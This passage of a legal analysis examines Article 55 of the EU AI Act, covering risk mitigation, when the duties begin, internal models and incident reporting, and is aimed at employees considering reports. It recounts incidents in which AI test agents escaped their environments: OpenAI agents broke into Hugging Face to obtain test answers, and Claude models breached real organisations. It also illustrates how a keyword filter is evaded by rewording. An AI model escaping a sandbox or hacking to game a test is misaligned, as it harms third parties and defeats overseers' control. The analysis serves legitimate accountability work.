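Under Recital 115, a provider should track and report serious incidents that happen "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The drafters evidently accepted that a model could cause grave harm even though its provider had tried to prevent it. This is a good reason to reject the strictest view, that every serious incident proves a breach. It does not show that the provider in such a case has complied, because it makes just as much sense to require reports from a company whose efforts were poor. The Court of Justice also uses recitals to help interpret an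 article but does not let them override it.

Article 55(2) adds an argument from the operative text. A provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission must then assess whether those means are adequate. In its early answers, the Commission expected such providers to take measures that are "adequate, effective, and proportionate", which is very close to the formula in the Digital Services Act. Those answers predate the final Code and are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

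The principle of proportionality supports the same conclusion. As Mougan and colleagues explain, EU measures must be suitable for their aim, necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and balanced, meaning that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. An order to remove a remote risk at ruinous cost would fail the requirement of balance. The principle limits what the Commission may demand, but it does not let a company do whatever it finds convenient.

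Mougan and colleagues apply proportionality to model testing, not to safeguards. They combine it with the precautionary principle, which gives the regulator a strong reason to continue evaluations until it has enough confidence in the risk estimate. When they weigh the burden on a provider, they consider the provider's size and how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". A launch date that the company chose seems to be self-inflicted, so the evaluator's managers could not rely on it heavily.

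Legal scholarship on Article 55 is still new. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) presents the first scholarly commentary devoted to the EU's provisions on general-purpose AI models, which includes a chapter on Article 55 by Hannes Bastians and Madalina Nicolai. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

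*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* supports the conduct reading. It links the Act's terms "state of the art" and "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality and to the safety-regulation principle that a company must make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. On that view, some risk may lawfully remain. However, the phrase "acceptable residual risk" appears in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 55 has no such phrase, and a supporter of the result reading would say that the legislature left it out on purpose.

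In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, under which private companies assess and mitigate risks to public interests, delegate political discretion. This discretion also fits an obligation of conduct, since a duty to achieve a fixed result would leave a company little to decide. Palumbo examines the delegation against case law that limits how far the EU may delegate such choices. A court that shared Palumbo's concern about delegation might give providers less freedom to decide how much risk is tolerable.

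On balance, the mitigation duty is best understood as an obligation of conduct with a minimum required result. The company must carry out the assessment, whatever its intentions. It must then take measures that a competent provider with the same information would expect to reduce the risk to a defensible level. This standard is objective, so a manager's sincere belief that an ineffective filter works does not help the company. The strict reading remains arguable because the text does not qualify the duty.

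### How the AI Office has applied the duty

The European Commission evidently regards a failure to mitigate systemic risks as an infringement in its own right. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites businesses that build on another company's model to complain if that company has infringed Articles 53 to 55. It lists evaluating models and assessing and mitigating systemic risks among the relevant obligations. The page directs insiders to the separate whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports.

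The AI Office first used its formal powers over model providers in late August 2026, when it sent them requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, and a legal note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mätzler is also well placed to know, since his firm represents model providers before the authorities. The 29th was a Saturday and is at most the date of a later batch.

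According to Mätzler, each document was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. A separate set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

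These questions fit the conduct reading, since they concern what companies do rather than how much risk remains. But this is weak evidence, because any investigator would begin by asking what a company has done, even under a strict obligation of result. The question about outside recommendations is more informative, because it suggests that the AI Office wants to know whether a provider responds when someone points out a danger. It would be odd for the office to care about a warning from an outside researcher but not one from the company's own evaluator.

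A request for information is only a preliminary step. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one can receive a second request and then a fine. Insufficient answers can also lead the AI Office to use its stronger powers, beginning with its own evaluation of the model, according to the note on Mondaq.

These requests appear to be the only public formal step on Article 55 so far. There seems to be no decision that providers or employees could use to judge what level of mitigation is enough. A decision about this year's conduct may still come, because the limitation period for fines is five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Implementing Regulation. Under the same regulation, the European Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

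### From no assessment to residual risk

Until there are decisions, an employee has to judge for herself how serious a failure must be before it is unlawful. The table lists five situations, from the clearest to the most doubtful.

| What the provider has done | Under an obligation of result | Under an obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Has not assessed a possible systemic risk | Breach | Breach |
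| Has found a serious risk and done nothing about it | Breach | Breach |
| Has added a safeguard that it knows does not work | Breach | Breach |
| Has added a safeguard whose effect experts dispute | Breach if the risk is in fact still too high | Depends on how the provider reached its decision |
| Has made a proper effort, but some risk remains | Breach if the remaining risk is too high | No breach unless new evidence calls for more |

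Omitting the biological tests was a failure to assess the risk. The company might reply that it had tested an almost identical model two months earlier and had written down why the results still held. That would be an assessment, though perhaps a poor one, and the dispute would then be about its quality. A cheap test that the model clearly fails might also be enough. But without a test or a written reason for not running one, the company has not assessed the risk.

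Article 55 does not let a provider accept a systemic risk instead of mitigating it, although providers that have found a serious risk and left it alone will often claim to have accepted it. A provider can still justify leaving a risk alone if it concluded from the evidence that the risk was too small to be systemic or that existing safeguards already dealt with it. A one-hour meeting may be long enough to reach that conclusion, but a competitor's upcoming launch is not a valid reason for it. Companies that follow the Code of Practice set levels of acceptable risk in advance, which makes these decisions easier to check.

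A safeguard that does not work is little better than none. Suppose the company blocks every request that contains the word "exploit", and its testers find that the model answers the same request if they write "bug" instead. The company has not made a proper effort, even though it could show the filter to an inspector, because no competent provider would expect the filter to reduce the risk. If the testers' finding never reached the managers, this may affect whether the Commission can impose a fine, but it does not make the filter more effective.

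It becomes doubtful that a company has broken the law when competent people disagree about how well a safeguard works. For example, two experts could reasonably disagree about a better filter that stops 80% of requests for help with an attack. One regards this as a large reduction. The other points out that an attacker can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The first expert replies that the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, which lowers the chance to about 49% per account. The second asks how hard it is to open a new account.

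In a dispute like this, neither the evaluator's opinion nor her manager's decides whether the company broke the law. Mougan and colleagues note that EU law gives regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, and they cite case law going back to 1991. That discretion belongs to the Commission, so a provider cannot rely on it against the Commission's own judgement. An insider can usefully report how the company reached its decision: whether it heard the people who disagreed, ran a test that could have settled the matter, and wrote down its reasons. A company that refused to run a two-day test because it feared the answer has a much weaker case than one that ran it and got an ambiguous result.

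Some risk will remain even after a proper effort. For example, attackers may discover an unforeseen trick four months after release. The trick's existence alone does not put the company in breach of the mitigation duty, but the duty continues, so the company must reassess the risk once it learns of the trick. If its monitoring team reports the problem in April and nobody has acted by June, the company has found a serious risk and done nothing about it. Although the model has not changed, an employee who reports the company in June has a strong case, whereas in March she would have had a weak one.

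### A safeguard that the company's own testers call weak

Suppose the evaluator's company does respond to her results. Two days before release, it adds a filter meant to stop the model from helping with network attacks. The testers try the filter and call it "weak" in their report. The company releases the model on schedule.

Whether the company is in breach depends on what the testers meant. If they got past the filter in 19 of 20 attempts with simple rewording, the company has released the model with a safeguard it knows does not work, which is very probably a breach. Or they may have meant that a skilled attacker can defeat the filter in an afternoon while a beginner cannot. The filter then reduces part of the risk, and whether that is enough depends on which danger her tests revealed. A filter that stops beginners may be enough if the model mainly gave beginners abilities they would otherwise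 lack, but it does little if the main danger was that the model made experts much faster.

The filter may also be only one of several safeguards. A company may not need a strong filter if it checks customers' identities before admitting them and monitors their accounts for signs of an attack. The evaluator may not know about these measures if another team runs them. Before reporting a failure to mitigate the risk, she would do well to ask what other safeguards exist, since an answer would either reassure her or strengthen her report.

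A company's managers may disagree with its testers. Article 55 does not give testers a veto, and some testers call every safeguard weak. But the managers need a reason to think the testers are wrong, and the testers' report is probably the best evidence in the file. If nobody responded to it, the company will find it hard to show that it made a proper effort. The company may also have a problem under Article 55(1)(a), which requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", because testing hardly serves that purpose if nobody considers the results.

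Whether the company breached its duty also depends on the alternatives it had. If a much stronger filter would have been ready ten days later, the company has to explain why it could not wait. A ten-day delay is a real burden, but it looks modest beside an attack on a hospital network, and the company set the release date itself. If the only stronger safeguard would have made the model refuse ordinary security work, such as helping a bank find flaws in its own systems, the choice was harder and a breach is less likely.

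The company's last defence will be that it intends to strengthen the filter in the next update. This can be a sensible plan for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, if somebody is responsible for the update, a date is set, and the company watches for attacks in the meantime. It is a poor defence if the company has published the weights, because an update does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

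## Models in development or used only inside the company

The evaluator's company plans to release its model within a week, so it will soon have every duty in Article 55, if it does not already. Many concerns arise much earlier. An engineer may notice in the second month of training that a model has become good at breaking into networks, or that partly trained copies are stored on a server that everyone in the company can access. Other employees work with a model that the company never intends to sell. All of these employees have a breach of Article 55 to report only if the article already binds the company, and the AI Act does not make clear when it starts to apply.

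### The conflicting provisions

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever the provider has its seat. A company places a model on the market when, as part of a commercial activity, it first supplies the model for use or distribution in the Union, even if it charges nothing. Article 2(1)(a) also covers providers "putting into service" AI systems, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union, but it does not extend this to models.

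Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception for research, development and prototyping before release. On their own, these provisions would appear to leave a company free to train a model however it liked until release.

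Other provisions seem to imply the opposite. Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends. Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

Supporters and opponents of applying the EU AI Act's model obligations to unreleased models can both cite Recital 97. Under the recital, the obligations should apply once a model is on the market, which includes when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. But it also provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant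 obligations.

### When the duties begin

On the narrow reading, a company has no duty under Article 55 until it releases the model in the EU. This reading follows the wording of Article 2 closely and can also explain the word "development" in Article 55, which may describe where a risk comes from rather than when the duty starts. For example, a provider that checks on release day whether the training data taught the model to write attack code is assessing a risk that stems from development.

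*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives this reading at most partial support. Pistillo concludes that research, testing and development before any deployment, including internal deployment, arguably fall outside the Act. But in a footnote he treats the duties that providers of covered models have before public release as a separate question, and gives Article 55 as an example of such a duty.

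The European Commission takes a broader view. In its early answers on general-purpose models, it acknowledged the exclusion in Article 2(8) "as a general matter", but said that some duties, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, concern the development phase of models intended for the market. It promised to clarify the point.

The European Commission clarified its position in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main training run that builds the model's general capabilities, which may follow smaller experimental runs. From then on, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* likewise states that once a model qualifies as general-purpose,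 the obligations apply from the start of pre-training.

The broad reading can mean two things. The duty may apply during training, as long as the company intends to release the model in the EU. Or it may apply only on release, but then also cover what the company failed to do during training. The difference matters if a company trains a model for four months without assessing any risk and then cancels the model. That company has broken the law under the first version but not under the second, because it never released the model.

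The European Commission's answers and guidelines fit the broad reading better, under which Article 55 applies before release. Article 52 is the strongest argument for that reading because it is part of the operative text. The Commission expects companies to estimate their total compute before they start the large pre-training run, so a company may have to notify the Commission months before it has a model ready to release. Defenders of the narrow reading could reply that Article 52 expressly regulates the time before release, while Article 55 does not. But they would also argue that a company becomes a "provider" only when it places a model on the market, and Article 52 plainly imposes a duty on providers before that point.

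The purpose of the rules also supports the broad reading. A thief can steal a model's weights during training, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. A duty that began only at release would come too late for such risks.

For a model meant for the EU market, the broad reading seems better, though not by much. Article 2(8) is an operative provision, while the references to the lifecycle are in recitals, and the guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they bind the Commission.

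### A model in training for release in the EU

In the Commission's view, a failure to mitigate systemic risks can be unlawful while the model is still in training. The Commission also applies the cybersecurity duty to the model's whole lifecycle, so an engineer who finds copies of a partly trained model on an open server could report inadequate cybersecurity immediately.

Missing tests are harder to judge at this stage. The European Commission accepts a combination of ongoing measures and more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. A company is not in breach merely because it has not run its full set of tests when training is 20% complete. Giving the model internet access for the first time looks like a key decision, so a company that does this without checking what the model might do online is in a weaker position.

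On the narrow reading, none of this is unlawful yet. The engineer would have to show that a breach on release is very likely, which is difficult when the release is six months away and the company still has time to run the tests. A schedule with no days for testing or a decision to cut the testing team's budget would help her. The two readings lead to almost the same result by the week before release, so the dispute matters less to the evaluator than to the engineer.

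The engineer can also check whether the company has notified the Commission. If the notification is overdue, the company has probably infringed Article 52 whichever reading of Article 55 is correct, so her report should mention the overdue notification as well as the missing risk assessment.

Her manager may answer that the company has notified the model but argued that it presents no systemic risk. According to the guidelines, the duties continue to apply unless the Commission accepts that argument. The company also cannot take the model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the mitigation duty, which presupposes that the duty applies.

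### A new version of a released model

Suppose the company released a model in November 2025 and has since trained it further to work as an autonomous programmer. The new version is still internal. Testers find that it can break into networks, which the old version could not do, but the company does not update its risk assessment. In the Commission's view, this failure to update is already unlawful.

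The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whether before or after release. If one version is already on the market, the company can no longer rely on the exclusion for research before release. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, describes a later version by the original provider as "never a new model". A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute creates a new model only if another company makes it.

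Not all lawyers think the line is so clear. Technology's Legal Edge advises providers and companies that build on their models to consider whether they have changed a model enough to make it a new one. It reports that institutions have quickly changed what a model can do by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), using far less than a third of the original compute. A court that looked at capabilities instead of the pre-training run might decide that the autonomous programmer is a new model. The company would then have the same duties as for any model in training.

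The Commission's approach can also give a company more time to comply. If the first version of a model came out in June 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply for that version. It could claim the same deadline for a version trained in October 2026 if the two are legally the same model. This argument follows from the Commission's definition, but it has the odd result that a company could keep releasing more dangerous versions for two years as long as it never started a new pre-training run. The Commission could reply that the extension was meant for models as they stood in August 2025. An employee who relies on the "same model" rule therefore needs to know when the first version was released.

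A product's name is not a reliable guide to whether the model is new. A company may give a new name to a lightly modified model, or keep the old name for one it has trained from scratch. It is more useful for an insider to find out which pre-training run the version comes from.

### A model used only for the company's own research

Pistillo uses "internal deployment" to describe when a company makes a model or system available only within its own organisation. This can be temporary, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If the company intends to release the model later, or developed it from one already on the market, the model belongs to one of the situations above. The hard case is a model from a new pre-training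 run that the company uses only for its own research and does not plan to release.

Such a model may be the company's most capable. Pistillo is particularly concerned about models that help to design and train their successors. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal.

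On the narrow reading, Article 55 does not apply to a model that never reaches the market. Pistillo examines two ways to avoid this result. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supply for use in the provider's own business. The EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a company's own business as commercial activity, and the AI Act does not require that supply be paid for. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and, as Pistillo concedes, leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

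He finds the other route more persuasive. To do useful work, a model needs tools, access to code and an interface, so a company will normally build it into an AI system. If staff in the company's Dublin office then use that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use in the Union. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as being on the market.

The company will rely on the recital's exception for purely internal processes, which the Commission interprets narrowly in its guidelines. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union. If an unreleased model screens every message that European customers send to the company's chatbot, it serves those customers indirectly,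 so the exception does not apply.

A research model is less obviously essential to any service. Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, made Google's data centres and model training more efficient. But Google could presumably have offered Gemini without those gains. If "essential" means that the company must need the internal model and not just benefit from it, the test is hard to meet.

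The exception for internal use may not cover models with systemic risk. In its early answers, the European Commission read recital 97 as limiting the exception to models without systemic risk. On that reading, a company that put a systemic-risk model into service in the Union could not rely on the exception, even if it used the model only internally. The Commission's later FAQ on the guidelines mentions essential processes and people's rights but does not repeat this limit. The omission makes the reading less certain, but it is not decisive because the FAQ gives only a short summary.

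The company could also argue that its model falls under Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exception narrow, since recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model trained to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception, but not a model that improves the training of the company's next product.

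Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as research. A company may also start with a purely scientific question and later use the answer in a product.

The company could also argue that an unreleased model falls outside the definition of systemic risk because it has no downstream customers, so its risks cannot spread across the value chain. The best reply is that the model can still have effects outside the company, for instance through the products it helps to train. Recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models that train other models.

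Pistillo also argues that it would be strange if the Act covered an internal system built on a modest model but not one built on the most capable model. This is a fair criticism of the narrow reading, although legislatures sometimes leave such gaps. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

Koivula and Koch conclude that it is unclear whether concerns about internal deployment alone qualify for whistleblower protection, and it is still unclear. Failing to mitigate risks from a small model built only to study deception is very probably outside Article 55. If a systemic-risk model helps to build products and the company's European staff use it, a breach is arguable, and the argument is stronger if the model also supports a service for European customers. If the company uses the model only in California,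 recital 97 does little to support that argument, because the definition of putting into service requires use in the Union. It is uncertain how much use in the Union is enough.

### A model released only outside the EU

A company that releases a model in Brazil and Japan but not in the EU has not placed it on the Union market, so Article 55 generally does not cover a failure to mitigate the model's risks. This is true even if the company has its seat in Paris, because the test in Article 2(1)(a) is where the company supplies the model. If a user in Brazil uses the model to attack a German hospital, Article 55 still generally does not apply, though the attack may well breach other laws.

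A model can reach the EU market even if its developer does not advertise it there. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include publishing a model in a public repository, and anyone in the EU can download a model from a website that does not block them. A foreign customer may also build the model into an app and sell it in Europe. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the original developer remains responsible in that case unless it has explicitly excluded distribution on the Union market. The licence terms and customer list can therefore help an employee check a claim that a model is "not available in Europe".

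The company may also use the model to serve Europeans without offering it to them. If the company sells a model only in the United States but uses it to decide which European users lose their accounts, the Commission would probably regard the model as being on the Union market, because the decisions affect those users' rights.

Often the company is only postponing the European release. If it launches the model in the United States in October and has set a European release date in November, the model is in development for the EU market, and the Commission considers that the mitigation duty already applies. If the company has promised Europe the model only "later", that is much weaker evidence that it intends to release the model there, and the employee would need more, such as a signed contract with a European customer.

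## The duty to report serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It is much easier to tell whether a provider has sent a report than whether it has done enough to mitigate a risk, which experts can disagree about.

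Reporting is an obligation of result. A company that knows of an event meeting the definition breaches the duty if it does not report in time, even if it tried to. An insider therefore needs to establish only that the event happened, that the model was involved, that the company knew, and that no report followed. The last fact may be the hardest to check, because probably only a few people in the legal department handle such reports and the AI Office does not publish them.

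Little practice outside the EU shows what counts as a serious incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49), which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission drafted guidance on this definition in September 2025 (European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025)). The draft covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and leaves out incidents under Article 55, but it is useful by analogy because both duties rely on the same definition.

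Point (a) covers death and serious harm to a person's health. If a hospital uses a dosing tool built on the company's model, the tool misplaces a decimal point, and a patient dies, the model has led to the death indirectly, through the tool and the nurse who trusted it. One victim is enough, because Article 3(49) does not require that a serious incident be able to spread at scale, as a systemic risk must.

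Under point (b), the harm is a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply. A six-hour power cut across a city is serious, but power is restored, so on a literal reading it qualifies only if it causes some permanent loss.

Point (c) covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as when a recruitment tool rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The Commission's draft would limit this to significant interference on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One rejected applicant would not be enough, though ten thousand might be. The limit is sensible, but it does not appear in Article 3(49).

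Point (d), which covers serious harm to property or the environment, sets no threshold in euros. The definition also leaves open whether damaged data counts as property, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

Many kinds of event can cause the harm. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, a malfunction under the draft guidance may be a sharp drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. A&O Shearman notes that the draft also considers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company would therefore struggle to argue that there was no incident if its model caused harm by following a criminal's instructions.

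### An AI system's incident, a model provider's duty

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, while Article 55 binds companies that provide models. A provider could therefore argue that only a system can have a serious incident, and that the company supplied only a component.

This would leave the duty with almost nothing to cover, since a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system. The definition also does not require the system to belong to the company that must report. Recital 115, as the European Commission reproduces it, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The better reading is that an incident in any system, including one a customer built, counts if the model contributed to it.

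It can still be hard to tell what the model contributed. In the hospital example, the model may have given the right dose, which the customer's software then displayed wrongly. The theft of a model's weights fits the definition even less well, because no system has malfunctioned and nobody has yet come to harm.

The Code of Practice deals with both problems. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Commitment 9 requires signatories to have processes for tracking and reporting incidents throughout the model's lifecycle. Reporting depends on whether the model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm can be enough. The Code also sets a deadline for each kind of harm and adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks.

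| Harm | Listed in Article 3(49) | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

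Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 for the same harms, so the Code seems to have borrowed them and added the 5-day period for cybersecurity.

A company that has not signed the Code is bound only by the requirement to report "without undue delay". It could take twelve days to report a death and still argue that it had acted promptly, but it would struggle to defend a delay of three months when competitors that signed the Code have to report within ten days.

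The deadlines are precise, but the events that trigger them are less clearly defined. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A signatory can still argue that a cybersecurity breach was not "serious".

### What a report must contain

According to act legal, the initial report covers seven items:

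- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can submit its analysis of the root cause later, together with any related patterns found in its monitoring. It must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same intervals.

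The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which in theory removes one of the most common reasons for not reporting. However, act legal doubts whether this assurance will hold in practice.

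### What an insider may see

An employee may come across a serious incident that nobody reported. Suppose the hospital writes to the company's support team about the patient's death, and the team leader closes the ticket, commenting that the customer's app was to blame. Ten days later, nobody has told the AI Office. If the company has signed the Code and had reason to suspect its model, it has missed the deadline, and the employee who finds the ticket has a strong case. The company could have reported the death and explained in the report why it blamed the app.

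If nobody had opened the letter, the company might reply that it did not know, but Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers to keep track of incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders clear channels for reporting. An unread inbox does not meet the requirement for clear channels. The employee would then report a failure to keep track of incidents, which is harder to prove than a missing report but does not depend on what the managers knew.

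A report can also be late or incomplete. A signatory that learns of the death on 1 March and reports it on 20 March is nine days late. That is a breach even if the report is complete, though the AI Office may not do much about it. Incomplete reports are harder to judge because the Code requires companies to report only to the best of their knowledge. A first report can say that the cause is unknown if that is true. If engineers found the cause the week before and a manager deleted their paragraph, the employee can report both the omission and the attempt to conceal the cause.

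A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. For example, a customer's agent running on the company's model starts to attack a supplier's network without being instructed to, and the supplier's firewall stops it. The company does not have to report this as a serious incident, because none of the four harms has occurred. The Code mentions near misses only as patterns that may belong in the report on an actual serious incident.

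Arnold and Llerena criticise this approach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They argue that governments should hear about model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, because reports required only after massive damage would give them little new information. They are criticising the laws of California, New York and Illinois, where three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The criticism also applies to Article 3(49), although that article's thresholds are far lower.

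The near miss is relevant to the duty to mitigate rather than the duty to report, because it is new evidence that the model will attack networks unprompted when a customer is using it. If the company does not respond to that evidence, an employee can report a failure to mitigate the risk. Her report is stronger if it presents the blocked attack as evidence of that failure. If she calls it an unreported serious incident, the company can easily answer that a blocked attack is not a serious incident.

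The evaluator's result is even further from a serious incident. Her model helped attack practice computers that the company had set up for the purpose, so it caused no harm outside the test. The duties to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks apply to the result, but nobody has to report it to the AI Office as an incident. That changes if a model under test reaches somebody else's computers, as happened at two companies in the summer of 2026.

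### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. As Arnold and Llerena recount, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with the usual filters switched off. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's statement in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they compromised parts of the platform's production infrastructure, the systems that serve real users.

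An agent built on two models is plainly an "AI system", and this one behaved in a way its developer did not intend. It is harder to show the required harm. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face matters to AI developers, but it is doubtful that it counts as critical infrastructure, and the disruption does not appear to have been irreversible. An infringement of fundamental-rights obligations would be plausible if the agents had taken personal data on a large scale, but the public accounts do not report this.

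The remaining category is serious harm to property. Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion imposed a real cost on a company uninvolved in the test, but they describe the financial harm as limited. A lawyer could argue that breaking into live servers is serious in itself, or that the intrusion was a nuisance that Hugging Face's engineers cleaned up. On Article 3(49) alone, the case could be decided either way.

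The duty to report is much clearer under the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, as Soares notes. An AI agent's intrusion into another company's production systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. In that case, the agent's developer had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

On 31 July, a senior Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September, confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. If OpenAI first linked its agents to the attack after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, a report made before OpenAI's own announcement on 21 July would have met the five-day deadline. The public accounts do not give the date of the report.

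Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The main argument against a duty to report is the exclusion for testing before release. MLex (2026) reported that legal experts and lawmakers were debating this exclusion by early September. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that limit applies to a model that was supposed to stay in a closed environment.

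The Commission's best answer relies on the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already available in Europe, as the trade association Digital SME Alliance stresses in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, so OpenAI had a duty to report for it, whether or not it also had one for the unreleased model. OpenAI would reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports as the company's account. But a model can lead to an incident "indirectly" without being its main cause.

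### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The test environments should have been isolated but were not. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found the three cases when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs after the OpenAI incident.

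The analysis of harm is much the same as for OpenAI, but the review also raises a question about timing. The Code's deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so Anthropic's five days presumably began when its reviewers found each case, even if the intrusion happened well before. An employee could still ask why nobody noticed the intrusion at the time, but that question concerns the duty to keep track of incidents.

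Anthropic also informed the Commission before going public, but the official's remarks do not show whether it filed a formal incident report. The Act does not prescribe a form for these reports, so an informal briefing might satisfy Article 55(1)(c) if it gave the relevant information. It would satisfy the Code only if it covered the seven items. An insider who hears that the Commission already knows would therefore need to find out what the company told the Commission, and when, to judge whether it met its duty to report.

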